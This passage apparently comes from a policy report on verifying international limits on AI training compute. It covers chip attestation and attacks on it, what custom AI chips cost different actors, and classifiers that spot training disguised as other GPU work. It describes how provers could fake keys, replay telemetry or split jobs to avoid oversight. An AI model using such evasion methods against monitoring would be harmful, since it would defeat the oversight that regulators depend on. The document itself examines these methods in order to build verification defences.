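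Inspectors could expose a crude version of this fraud by counting the chips, since a data centre with 10,000 chips should not send reports from 10,100. A more careful prover would certify a second key for a real chip. That chip could then do forbidden work while the laptop reported in its name, and the counts would still match.

To prevent this, inspectors could visit the site, obtain each chip's public key from the chip itself and afterwards accept only reports signed with that key. They would have to repeat the visit after each firmware update that changed the key. The vendor could instead publish every certificate in a log that nobody can edit, and the verifier would reject any certificate missing from it. Everyone could then see if the same chip and firmware version had two different keys. The verifier would still have to trust that the vendor had been honest when it put the keys in the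 chips.

### Guards, cameras and enclosures

The most direct defence against physical attacks is to keep people away from the hardware. The forum post describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. Such a site provides the physical security that the vendors' guarantees depend on, but the verifier has to trust whoever employs the guards.

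A rival state would hardly trust guards who worked for the prover. The verifier might accept guards from both countries or from a neutral one. The prover could still refuse, because guards close enough to protect a server could also steal from it. Baker and colleagues propose jointly secured sites only for small clusters that would analyse evidence, and they list building even these as an open challenge.

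Tamper-evident cameras and enclosures would require fewer foreigners in the building. The camera records anyone who approaches a rack, and the enclosure shows damage if someone opens it. They give the verifier a reason to reject reports from a server after someone has been inside it, but they don't prevent the theft of a key. The verifier has to trust that the prover can't fake the pictures or replace a broken seal, so it would want to design these devices or examine them thoroughly. Baker and colleagues also list tamper-proof server enclosures, which would have to prevent access altogether, among the hardware that still needs developing.

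The published attacks are so fast that seals and cameras would have to meet a demanding standard. An annual inspection would be of little use if someone could open and close the seal without leaving a trace, and a 15-minute camera failure might give an attacker enough time. Inspectors would also have to attend repairs. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and if 5% of them needed opening each year, that would mean more than one visit a week.

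Sealing a server also doesn't protect against the use of a key that the prover copied beforehand. Intel's processors have a factory reset that gives the machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Inspectors could watch the reset, record the new identity and then seal the server. They couldn't have the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted from Milan replaced in this way, because AMD burns it into the chip during manufacture.

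### Updates and revocation

When the weakness is in firmware, the vendor can often fix it, and the verifier can require evidence of the fix. After Google researchers found a way to defeat SEV's protection, AMD released an update, and a confidential virtual machine can use attestation to confirm that it is installed. AMD's current firmware also checks the memory for one kind of physical interference each time the server starts, and the attestation report records the check. Such updates restore confidence in the repaired chips if the verifier trusts the vendor to have understood the problem and fixed it honestly.

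A firmware update gives an AMD chip a new key, but anyone who has the chip's root secret can calculate its keys for all firmware versions. No update can restore trust in a chip whose root secret has leaked, so the verifier has to reject that chip permanently. If the verifier can't tell which chips are affected, it may have to reject the whole generation, and an honest prover would have to replace its CPUs and perhaps the servers built around them.

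Revocation is the usual way to reject a stolen key. The vendor adds the key's certificate to a public list, and verifiers refuse any report that depends on that certificate. This limits the damage once somebody discovers the theft, but copying a key leaves the original working normally, so the theft may go unnoticed. The verifier also has to rely on the vendor to act promptly.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their work on Milan on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. Such embargoes are normal and give the vendor time to prepare an update. AMD had announced the underlying flaw in 2021, but it knew about the working exploit for four months before telling the public. A government that distrusted AMD would have to wonder who else knew. A treaty could require vendors to warn both sides at the same time, although both could then exploit the flaw.

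AI systems that find vulnerabilities may reduce the work both for attackers looking for such flaws and for vendors or verifiers trying to find them first. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's firmware extensively because the 2021 announcement gave no technical details, and AI might reduce the skilled labor that this kind of work requires.

### Tying a report to a known data centre

If a guarded site is the best available protection, the verifier needs to know that a report came from one. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this. The forum post's author can run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get an Intel report that looks just like one from Google's cloud, because Google adds no signature showing where the machine is.

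Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, supply the missing signature by using a second root of trust. The host server has a trusted platform module (TPM), the same kind of security component that video games use to check a player's computer. The cloud company certifies this module's key, just as Intel certifies the CPU's. A check has three parts:

1. Software inside the confidential virtual machine obtains a signed report from the CPU and a signed start-up record from the TPM.
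2. The verifier checks the first against Intel's certificates and the second against the cloud company's.
3. It compares the measurements that appear in both. They must agree, which prevents the prover from combining a report from a server in its own laboratory with a TPM record from the cloud.

The researchers tested the method on Google's cloud with Intel processors. They also proved mathematically that it resists such substitutions even when an attacker controls the host's software. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the virtual machine only at launch and has no registers for recording what the machine loads later. If an attacker defeats the link to the TPM, the verifier still has the protection of ordinary attestation.

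The method again depends on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the server, and the verifier has to trust the cloud company for that. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is justified because a company caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is plausible when the prover is a small firm renting machines from Google, but it fails when the prover is the cloud company itself. It is also doubtful when the prover is the government of the country where the company operates, because a state may value a secret training run more than the reputation of one of its companies.

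### Organisations that vouch for chips

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does a similar job without the TPM. An organisation reads the permanent identifier of each CPU it manages and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the chip's identifier matches one of the organisation's certificates. A report from a machine the organisation doesn't manage would contain an identifier that matches none of them. A key stolen from that machine wouldn't help an attacker, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine.

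The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, while Rezabek and colleagues measured 300 to 550 milliseconds for reading a TPM. TEE Anchor works with Intel's and AMD's processors and should work with Arm's, which Sakurai could test only in simulation. The organisation can also revoke its certificate as soon as it suspects a problem, without waiting for the vendor.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a statement about each machine, but it covers only Intel's technology. AMD issues a special key only to cloud companies it has registered. The key shows which company a report came from, but not which chip.

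All these schemes rely on the organisation that vouches for a machine to protect it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to such a machine. A prover that vouched for its own servers could steal a key from one of them and still pass every check. Between rival states, a joint inspection body would have to issue the certificates, and each certificate would be only as reliable as the seals and cameras that have protected the server since the last inspection. The schemes also can't stop someone who controls the vendor's certifying key from issuing a second key for a chip the inspectors have already approved.

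The Proof of Cloud Alliance is closer to what a treaty would need, because its members don't have to trust one another. Secret Labs, one of the founders, describes it as a group of companies that check whether each other's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. They record each chip and its location in a shared register, and a new entry needs a majority vote. If a treaty had only two states, a majority would require both to agree, so either could block the other's chips.

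The alliance plans to add cryptographic checks like those of Rezabek and colleagues, and later continuous monitoring. At the first level, the only one operating when the forum post appeared, human witnesses confirm where each CPU is. That is slow for AI data centres. About 10,000 GPUs would need 139 Nvidia Rubin racks, which contain around 5,000 CPUs. At ten minutes per CPU, witnessing them all would take more than 800 hours, though a team of 20 could finish in about a week.

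### Redesigned memory encryption

Better hardware would let the verifier rely less on guards. The main weakness is that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same encrypted result. A stronger design would change the result with every write. Intel's SGX processors for personal computers used to do this, but Sakurai reports that Intel discontinued them, partly because of performance.

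Some recent Intel server processors offer partial protection. According to Intel (2026), the processor can store a 28-bit check value with each small block of memory and use it to detect whether anyone has altered the block. A random change would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. Intel recommends the feature against attacks like KU Leuven's, which interfere with memory. It can't detect someone who only reads the encrypted data, since reading alters nothing. The check values also take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, so the server becomes less reliable. That may matter in a training run on thousands of machines, where one failure can interrupt the whole job.

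AMD's newer processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks several earlier software attacks. But the encrypted data still travels from the processor to the memory chips, and the TEE.fail attack worked on a recent AMD processor with this feature.

A full redesign would restore much of attestation's intended protection against an owner with physical access, and the verifier would need to trust only the vendor. It would not protect against attacks on the processor itself or flaws in firmware. It would also require new processors, because no update can change the encryption circuits in existing ones. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for new processors unrealistic.

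## What does it cost to make an AI chip, and who could afford it?

If better processors prevented the attacks on keys and firmware, a prover could evade attestation only by making its own chips or altering someone else's. It wouldn't need to own a factory. Most companies that sell AI chips only design them, and pay a foundry to manufacture them. The design work and the masks used to print the circuits cost the same however many chips the company orders, while the cost of wafers, memory and packaging rises with the number of chips.

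### Designing the chip

Designing an advanced AI chip can cost roughly half a billion dollars, industry sources told Reuters (TechCentral, *Anthropic mulls building its own AI chips*). The money pays for skilled engineers and for making sure the foundry can produce the chip without defects.

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) gave a higher estimate, $725 million, for designing a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process. (The number of nanometres labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are newer.) Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* lists the two largest items as software, at about $314 million, and verification (checking the design for errors before manufacturing), at about $154 million.

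Several publications argue that the IBS figures are misleading. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out that the estimate assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* says the estimate probably covers a whole family of chips, since Apple, for example, had nine products on TSMC's 3 nm processes.

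IBS has also lowered its own estimates over time. Semiconductor Engineering compared IBS's 2014 and 2018 charts and found that the estimated cost of a 16 or 14 nm chip had fallen from about $310 million to $106 million, and that of a 28 nm chip from about $85 million to $51 million. Either the early estimates were too high or design became much cheaper as the technology matured. Similar reductions would lower IBS's estimate for a 5 nm chip from $542 million to about $280 million, and its estimate for a 7 nm chip to about $160 million.

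Actual spending is consistent with this. Innovium, a start-up that made networking chips, had raised $402 million by the time Marvell bought it in 2021, and still had $145 million in cash. It had therefore spent about $257 million on three generations of chips, the last of them at 7 nm. Semiconductor Engineering still describes the IBS figures as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

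Designers keep costs down by reusing their own work and licensing ready-made circuit designs, called IP blocks. Prices for these blocks vary widely. One Arm customer saved 80 engineer-years by starting from a design Arm had already tested. Licences for design software are a smaller concern.

Someone making chips to evade a treaty could save more. A commercial chip has to run many customers' programs, while theirs might only have to run a single training job, so the largest item in the IBS estimate would shrink. Skimping on verification would be riskier, because an error found after manufacturing can mean paying for new masks.

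A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the design goes to the foundry, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says its first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months, partly because its own AI models sped up the work. Broadcom, which has long experience with custom chips, handled much of the engineering, so a newcomer working alone would probably take longer. But if AI models keep improving at this work, a secret design team could become smaller and faster.

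### Manufacturing the chip

A foundry prints each layer of a chip through a mask, which works like a stencil, and every new design needs its own set of masks. A set costs over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and around $40 million at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis.

*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public figures on the cost of each additional chip. The two large pieces of silicon that do the B200's calculations, called dies, account for only about $900 of the $6,400. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 a wafer and that about 60% of the dies work, which implies about 38 good dies per wafer.

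The B200's 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cost about $2,900, at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Joining the dies and memory into one unit, called advanced packaging, costs another $1,100. If this step fails, the dies and memory are lost. Such failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip (Epoch AI's range is $420 to $1,700). The remaining $500 or so covers the circuit board, power supply, assembly and testing.

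These estimates leave out research, servers, networking and the data centre. Memory has also become more expensive. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Sims reported in July 2026 that memory makers had raised their prices fivefold since the previous year (*TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*). A B200 may therefore now cost well over $6,400 to make.

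Wafer prices are rising as well, but they affect a chip's cost less. TSMC's 2 nm wafers reportedly cost $30,000 each (TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025)). Doubling the price of a B200's wafers would add only about $900 to the chip's cost, plus somewhat higher losses in packaging.

### Building a foundry

A prover that couldn't use anyone else's foundry would have to build its own. TechSpot gives a figure of $28 billion for a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, and a 3 nm factory would cost about $8 billion less. These figures are roughly 40 to 55 times the cost of designing a chip.

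Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines account for much of the cost. The newest type is projected to cost $350 million each, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. The Dutch company ASML supplies EUV machines, and export restrictions already limit who can buy them. A new factory is also hard to hide, and Ansari cites an assessment that the technology for monitoring factory construction is ready.

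### How many chips would a violation need?

The average cost depends heavily on how many chips the prover makes:

cost per chip = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + unit cost

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it. In a year (about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds), one chip does about 1.26 × 10²² operations. Reaching MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year would take about 80 chips, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 7,900.

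With a fixed cost of $500 million and a unit cost of $6,400, the 80 chips would cost about $6.3 million each, almost all of it for the design, and the 7,900 chips would cost about $70,000 each. The table compares these costs with those for the lower design estimate and for two older processes. The 7 nm chip has a quarter of the newer chip's speed, and the 28 nm chip has a fortieth. These speeds and the older chips' unit costs are assumptions for illustration, and the fixed costs are assumed to include masks. A 7 nm wafer costs under $9,000, according to techovedas' *Breaking Down the Cost*, but the chip would still need memory and packaging.

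| Process | Fixed cost | Unit cost | Chips for 10²⁴ | Total | Chips for 10²⁶ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, higher estimate | $500 million | $6,400 | 80 | $501 million | 7,900 | $551 million |
| Advanced, lower estimate | $280 million | $6,400 | 80 | $281 million | 7,900 | $331 million |
| 7 nm | $160 million | $3,000 | 320 | $161 million | 31,700 | $255 million |
| 28 nm | $51 million | $1,000 | 3,200 | $54 million | 317,000 | $368 million |

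For the smaller run, the oldest process is by far the cheapest, but Shavit's chip register would not cover it, because the register includes only factories working at 14 nm or finer. For the larger run, the oldest process saves no money, and a data centre with 317,000 slow chips would need far more space and electricity than one with 7,900 fast ones. A low treaty limit therefore makes custom chips practical for more actors.

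### Making, smuggling or altering

In the reported sale of 8,000 AI chips to Russia, the buyer paid at most $37,500 per chip. At that price, 80 smuggled chips would cost $3 million, far less than any row of the table. The larger run would need 7,900 chips for about $296 million, which is similar to the cost of making them. The break-even point is

fixed cost ÷ (price of a smuggled chip − unit cost)

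or between about 9,000 and 16,000 advanced chips, depending on the design estimate. Below that number, a prover who cares only about money would smuggle. Smuggled chips also come with working software, and the prover can have them within months.

Making chips on an unmonitored production line has one advantage over smuggling them, which is that the chips were never on the register. If the register works, a smuggled chip shows up as missing.

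There seems to be no published price for secretly altering an existing chip design, but mask costs give a rough idea. If a designer or foundry added a malicious circuit before the masks were made, manufacturing it would cost almost nothing extra. If the masks already existed, replacing all of them would cost between $10 million and $40 million on a modern process, and changing only a few layers should cost less. Each altered chip would then cost the same as an unaltered one. The prover would have to pay the engineers who designed the alteration and keep everyone who knew about it quiet, but it would avoid most of the cost of a new chip. Altering an existing design is clearly the better option for anyone with influence over a chip company.

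### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari sorts potential attackers of governance hardware into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid the cost of licences or reporting, and mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also attack the hardware, for instance by disturbing a chip's voltage or measuring its power use, but only selectively. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole chip.

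Ansari argues that even states could not economically do this to thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger from a state is a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing, which then appears in every chip. Ansari's tamper-evident standard is meant for states. For companies and non-state groups, the hardware only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance.

The tiers are useful because they classify actors by what they can do at scale, but recent events have made them less distinct. Some physical attacks are now within reach of an ordinary company, because published versions need under $1,000 of equipment. Whether an attack is practical at scale also depends on the treaty limit. A well-equipped laboratory could manage to edit 80 chips by hand, though editing 7,900 may be absurd. The taxonomy also treats supply-chain attacks as something only states can do,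 although several AI companies now design their own chips.

### Criminal groups and small firms

A criminal group would have little reason to spend $54 million on a 28 nm chip, though it might be able to raise the money, because it could smuggle 80 much better chips for $3 million or rent computing power under a false name. To make its own chip, it would also need a foundry to accept the order, and the foundry would have the complete layout. Ansari's tiers fit these groups fairly well.

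Innovium shows that a small firm can finance an advanced chip, but it took ten rounds of investment, and investors expect to know what they are paying for. Manufacturing capacity is also scarce. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC had increased its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, also describes a shortage of some advanced packaging. By November, some TSMC customers faced the prospect of paying in advance (TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026)). An unknown firm with a small order and no public product would be served last.

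### AI laboratories and cloud companies

Money is no longer much of an obstacle for the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $30 billion a year in April 2026, so a $500 million chip design would have cost it less than 2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic was only considering making a chip then, but by August it was building a design team, according to Wang (2026), in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*. Samsung was reportedly going to manufacture the chip (Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*).

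OpenAI is further along, and its project shows how many outside companies such a chip involves. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that Broadcom helped design the chip, called Jalapeño, TSMC manufactures it, SK Hynix and Samsung supply Broadcom with memory, and Celestica will build the servers. A laboratory that wanted a secret chip would have to deceive most of these companies or persuade them to keep quiet. They are in several countries, and each could lose other customers by keeping the secret.

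A declared chip raises a different problem if the company under inspection helped design the hardware that produces the attestation. OpenAI helped design Jalapeño and will be its only user, so no outside customer will have a commercial reason to examine it. There is no evidence that any laboratory has abused this position, but a regulator would need access to an in-house chip's design and samples to take apart, much as one government would need them to check another's chip.

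Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon are in a stronger position still, because they already have AI chips in mass production. They have paid the fixed cost, so 7,900 extra chips would cost only about $51 million to manufacture, assuming unit costs like the B200's. At 38 good dies per wafer, and allowing for packaging failures, the order would take roughly 500 wafers, about 0.3% of what TSMC can process in a month at 3 nm alone. That is too few to notice in the foundry's total output, so a verifier would need the records of individual wafers and packages, which belong to companies that Google and Amazon don't control.

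### Middle powers

Most middle-sized countries could pay for a chip design, and some could afford a foundry, but few could get everything else an AI chip needs. South Korea comes closest, since Samsung runs an advanced foundry and both Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Taiwan has TSMC but buys memory from abroad.

Japan is trying to return to leading-edge chipmaking through Rapidus, a foundry set up in 2022 by eight large companies, including SoftBank, Sony and Toyota. It plans to charge the equivalent of $18,500 to $21,500 for a 2 nm wafer, about $10,000 less than TSMC, according to *Кремниевые пластины TSMC дорожают, а японцы из Rapidus хотят переманить клиентов* (2026). Rapidus is negotiating with more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, and aims to start 1.4 nm production by 2029. A foundry with that many foreign customers would struggle to hide a government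 project, but it would give Japan a domestic option it did not have a few years ago.

Ansari puts all these countries in the same tier as China and the United States. A country with a good laboratory but no foundry can attack finished chips, but it cannot put a back door into a production run without infiltrating a foreign company. For a verifier, such a country is more like a rich non-state group than a chipmaking power.

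### China

China already makes AI chips in large numbers without TSMC. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report based on The Wall Street Journal. About half should be from its Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the 950PR on a 7 nm-class process without EUV machines and gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC.

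Even so, a secret project would need only a small share of this output. If each chip had a quarter of the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 31,700 chips, or about 2% of Huawei's shipments for the year. Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can supply, but a government could put its own order first.

Memory is the hardest component to obtain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. A source told Reuters that Chinese companies had been buying it through grey-market channels since the US tightened its controls in December 2024 (CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, 2026). The shortage has pushed the price of Huawei's 950DT card above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. A large secret project would need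 to buy HBM from abroad unless it used stockpiled or slower memory, so foreign memory makers and customs officials might notice it.

Otherwise, secrecy seems achievable. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM and has not said where or how it is made. Two new factories will be dedicated to Huawei's chips, and it is unclear who owns them. If outsiders can't tell where a major component of a publicly sold product comes from, they would probably struggle to find a few hundred unannounced wafers.

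### The United States

The United States has the designers, the money and a domestic memory maker, Micron. Most of its advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, but Intel is increasing production on its 2 nm-class process. The government could therefore, in principle, have a secret chip made within the country. A design prepared for TSMC would need substantial rework before Intel could manufacture it.

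An American project might be harder to keep secret than a Chinese one, because private companies with many employees and foreign partners would do most of the work. But the U.S. government would have little need for a new chip, since a cooperative American vendor could alter an existing design or certify a false key for much less money.

Criminals, most firms and many states therefore cannot afford a custom chip, but the two countries whose agreement matters most both can.

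### How long will manufacturing stay concentrated?

The best protection against secret chips is that few companies can make the parts. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. A prover could therefore conceal a secret order for dies among orders for phone and laptop chips. Secret orders for packaging or HBM would be much easier to notice, so inspectors might do better to start with the packaging plants and memory makers. A prover could avoid both by using ordinary memory and simpler packaging, but its chips would then be slower and it would need more of them.

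This concentration is weakening, but forecasts differ on how quickly. The Taiwanese report says Chinese manufacturers plan to increase production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, thinks Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones, and expects the capacity shortage to ease considerably in about five years. But analysts think China will need at least ten years to match current EUV machines. Production can also fall behind schedule. The Chinese memory maker CXMT intended to start producing an older type of HBM in 2026, but Downing's report suggests that it had not yet reached volume production by late November.

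Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls lead the rival country to develop its own chip industry faster, while lenient ones let smuggling continue. In either case, the secure meters that Ansari describes would probably come too late for China's new factories. Even if chip companies began work on them now, estimated development and deployment times would put the meters into wide use between about 2032 and 2034, after China's target date for those factories.

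## How does attestation compare with software-based monitoring?

A regulator can learn a good deal about AI chips even if the chips contain no signing key. Cloud companies already keep customer records, and ordinary software can log what a machine is doing. How much the regulator can trust this information depends mostly on who controls the machine that produces it.

Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A customer rents 8,000 GPUs from a cloud company for 60 days and declares that it will run climate simulations, but trains a large language model instead. If each GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it, the run takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the customer has broken the law by not reporting it.

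### Bills and identity checks

The cloud company knows how many GPUs the customer rented and for how long, because it charges for them. At peak speed, 8,000 GPUs could do 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. The bill therefore shows that the customer could have trained a reportable model, but not that it did.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) see billing records mainly as a way for a cloud company to identify which customers to examine closely. Few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so the company can ignore the rest. They judge that customers would find billing records very difficult or impossible to alter. The cloud company could alter them easily, so this kind of monitoring depends on its honesty.

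A customer can evade the filter by splitting the job between cloud companies. If it rented 1,600 GPUs from each of five companies, each bill would show at most 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report in a standard format so that a regulator can combine their figures. They also suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer could start training a model with one company and continue with another. Billing records don't exist for a developer that owns its chips.

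Identity checks work like the "know your customer" rules for banks. Cloud companies already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but a customer can fake much of this. For the few customers who want very large clusters, Heim and colleagues point to the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. In the example, such a check might reveal that an AI company set up the "climate institute" last month, but it would probably find nothing wrong if a real institute had lent the company its name.

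Ansari rated identity checks "near-term" in April 2026. One cloud company can do them without much difficulty, but a customer it turns away can go to another. In September, Ansari added that the checks are harder for inference than for training. A training customer usually commits to a long job on a large cluster, while inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software.

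### Classifying jobs from usage data

A GPU constantly measures its own power draw, its temperature, and how busy its processor and memory are. Different jobs produce different patterns in these readings, so a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can estimate what kind of job is running without seeing the customer's code or data.

The most quoted result is an accuracy of 95% on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. Ansari's April taxonomy describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment tested how well classifiers could tell neural networks apart. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected readings from 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 GPUs. All the jobs involved neural networks, most of them for processing images. There were ten kinds of network in 26 variants, and the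 best classifier identified the variant from one minute of readings with 93% accuracy. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to at least 95% by summarising the whole job instead of one minute.

The data contained no simulations, so the classifier never had to tell AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody had tried to disguise a job either. The score may also be somewhat too high. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the data by recording, so recordings of the same job could be in both the training and test sets. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

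A newer experiment is much closer to the example. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The runs included training, inference, 65 runs of scientific computing such as particle simulations, and other work such as video processing. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. Their classifier used nine standard readings, taken once a second, and was right 98.2% of the time over the whole collection.

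The classifier was then tested over five rounds, in which one side invented new ways to disguise training and the other retrained the classifier to recognise them. It caught about 92% of cases on average when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. It did worst when the evader had been able to study the previous version of the classifier, with detection rates between 43% and 87%. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

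The fake climate simulation would therefore probably be flagged. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, although the largest tests used eight GPUs rather than 8,000. Disguising a job also slows it down, and the customer pays for the extra time. The customer can't avoid this cost entirely, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

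False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of samples that weren't training. If a cloud company had 10,000 large jobs and 100 of them were secret training, these rates would produce about 400 flags, about 300 of them false. Each sample covers only 30 seconds, so random errors would average out over a long job. But a legitimate simulation that resembles training would keep being flagged, and the company would have to ask the customer for an explanation.

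### Who controls the readings?

These results are useful only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the hypervisor or the main operating system, so the cloud company can take the readings itself. Genuine readings therefore depend on the cloud company's honesty, not the customer's. Their assumption may not hold if the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system.

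The readings are much less useful if the machines' owner is the suspect. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the owner's control reads the GPU's counters. The owner could make up the numbers, or replay a recording of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. A better classifier would not help, because it would be correctly classifying false readings.

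More detailed logging has the same weakness. A logging program could record every program that starts and every file those programs read. In the example, the records would soon contradict the customer's declaration, since a climate simulation would not need to read billions of pages of text. But an owner with full control of the operating system can stop the logging program, change it or edit its records.

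Even an honest cloud company might not want a monitoring program. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies normally can't keep or inspect customers' code and data, and have designed their services that way. Detailed monitoring can also slow jobs down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which reads a GPU's more detailed performance counters and makes jobs take roughly 13 to 54 times as long. Taking only the basic readings adds almost no time.

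Attestation addresses the problem of a dishonest owner. Rahman and Tajdari list three things a verifier would need to trust readings from the owner's machines: a way to read the counters that the owner can't tamper with; a signature on the readings from a key in the hardware, with protection against replays; and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. The last two are also how a chip attests to its software. The verifier then has to trust the chip and its vendor instead of the owner. To falsify the record, the owner would have to extract a key or subvert firmware, which can be cheap but is still much harder than editing a file.

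Attestation alone wouldn't expose AI training disguised as a climate simulation, because someone would still have to recognise the hashed program as training. A classifier might detect the deception sooner. The two methods therefore work best together, with the classifier used to interpret the readings and attestation to show that they are genuine.

Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores monitoring GPUs without trusted hardware. The method measures how long calculations take and how memory behaves, both of which depend on what the GPU is actually doing, rather than relying on the vendor's counters or firmware. The results are statistical signs that a GPU is in use, so they are weaker evidence than a signed record. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying jobs from non-invasive measurements such as power use would probably be difficult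 when the adversary is a state. It might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because the classifier could then learn from correctly labelled examples of the state's own jobs.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier who distrusts the records can repeat some of the work. The prover hands over its program, inputs and results. The verifier picks a random sample, runs it again on trusted machines and checks whether the results match. This works even if the prover is dishonest, because a false result in the sample should fail to match.

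Results often fail to match even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

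The first of two ways to deal with this in inference is to remove the variation. If the model, software and type of GPU are all fixed, specially written code can give exactly the same result each time, and the verifier only has to check that the two results match. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own verification service, takes this approach. It requires an exact match because if even one bit could differ, a verifier couldn't tell an honest mismatch from a dishonest one.

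Karvonen and colleagues allow for some differences between the prover's output and the verifier's, and measure them. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, each picked partly at random. If the prover and verifier use the same seed (the number that starts the random choices), more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The verifier scores how far each token is from the one it would have generated, then averages the scores. Within 300 tokens, the average score almost perfectly separated an honest service from one that had secretly compressed its model to four bits per weight. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs.

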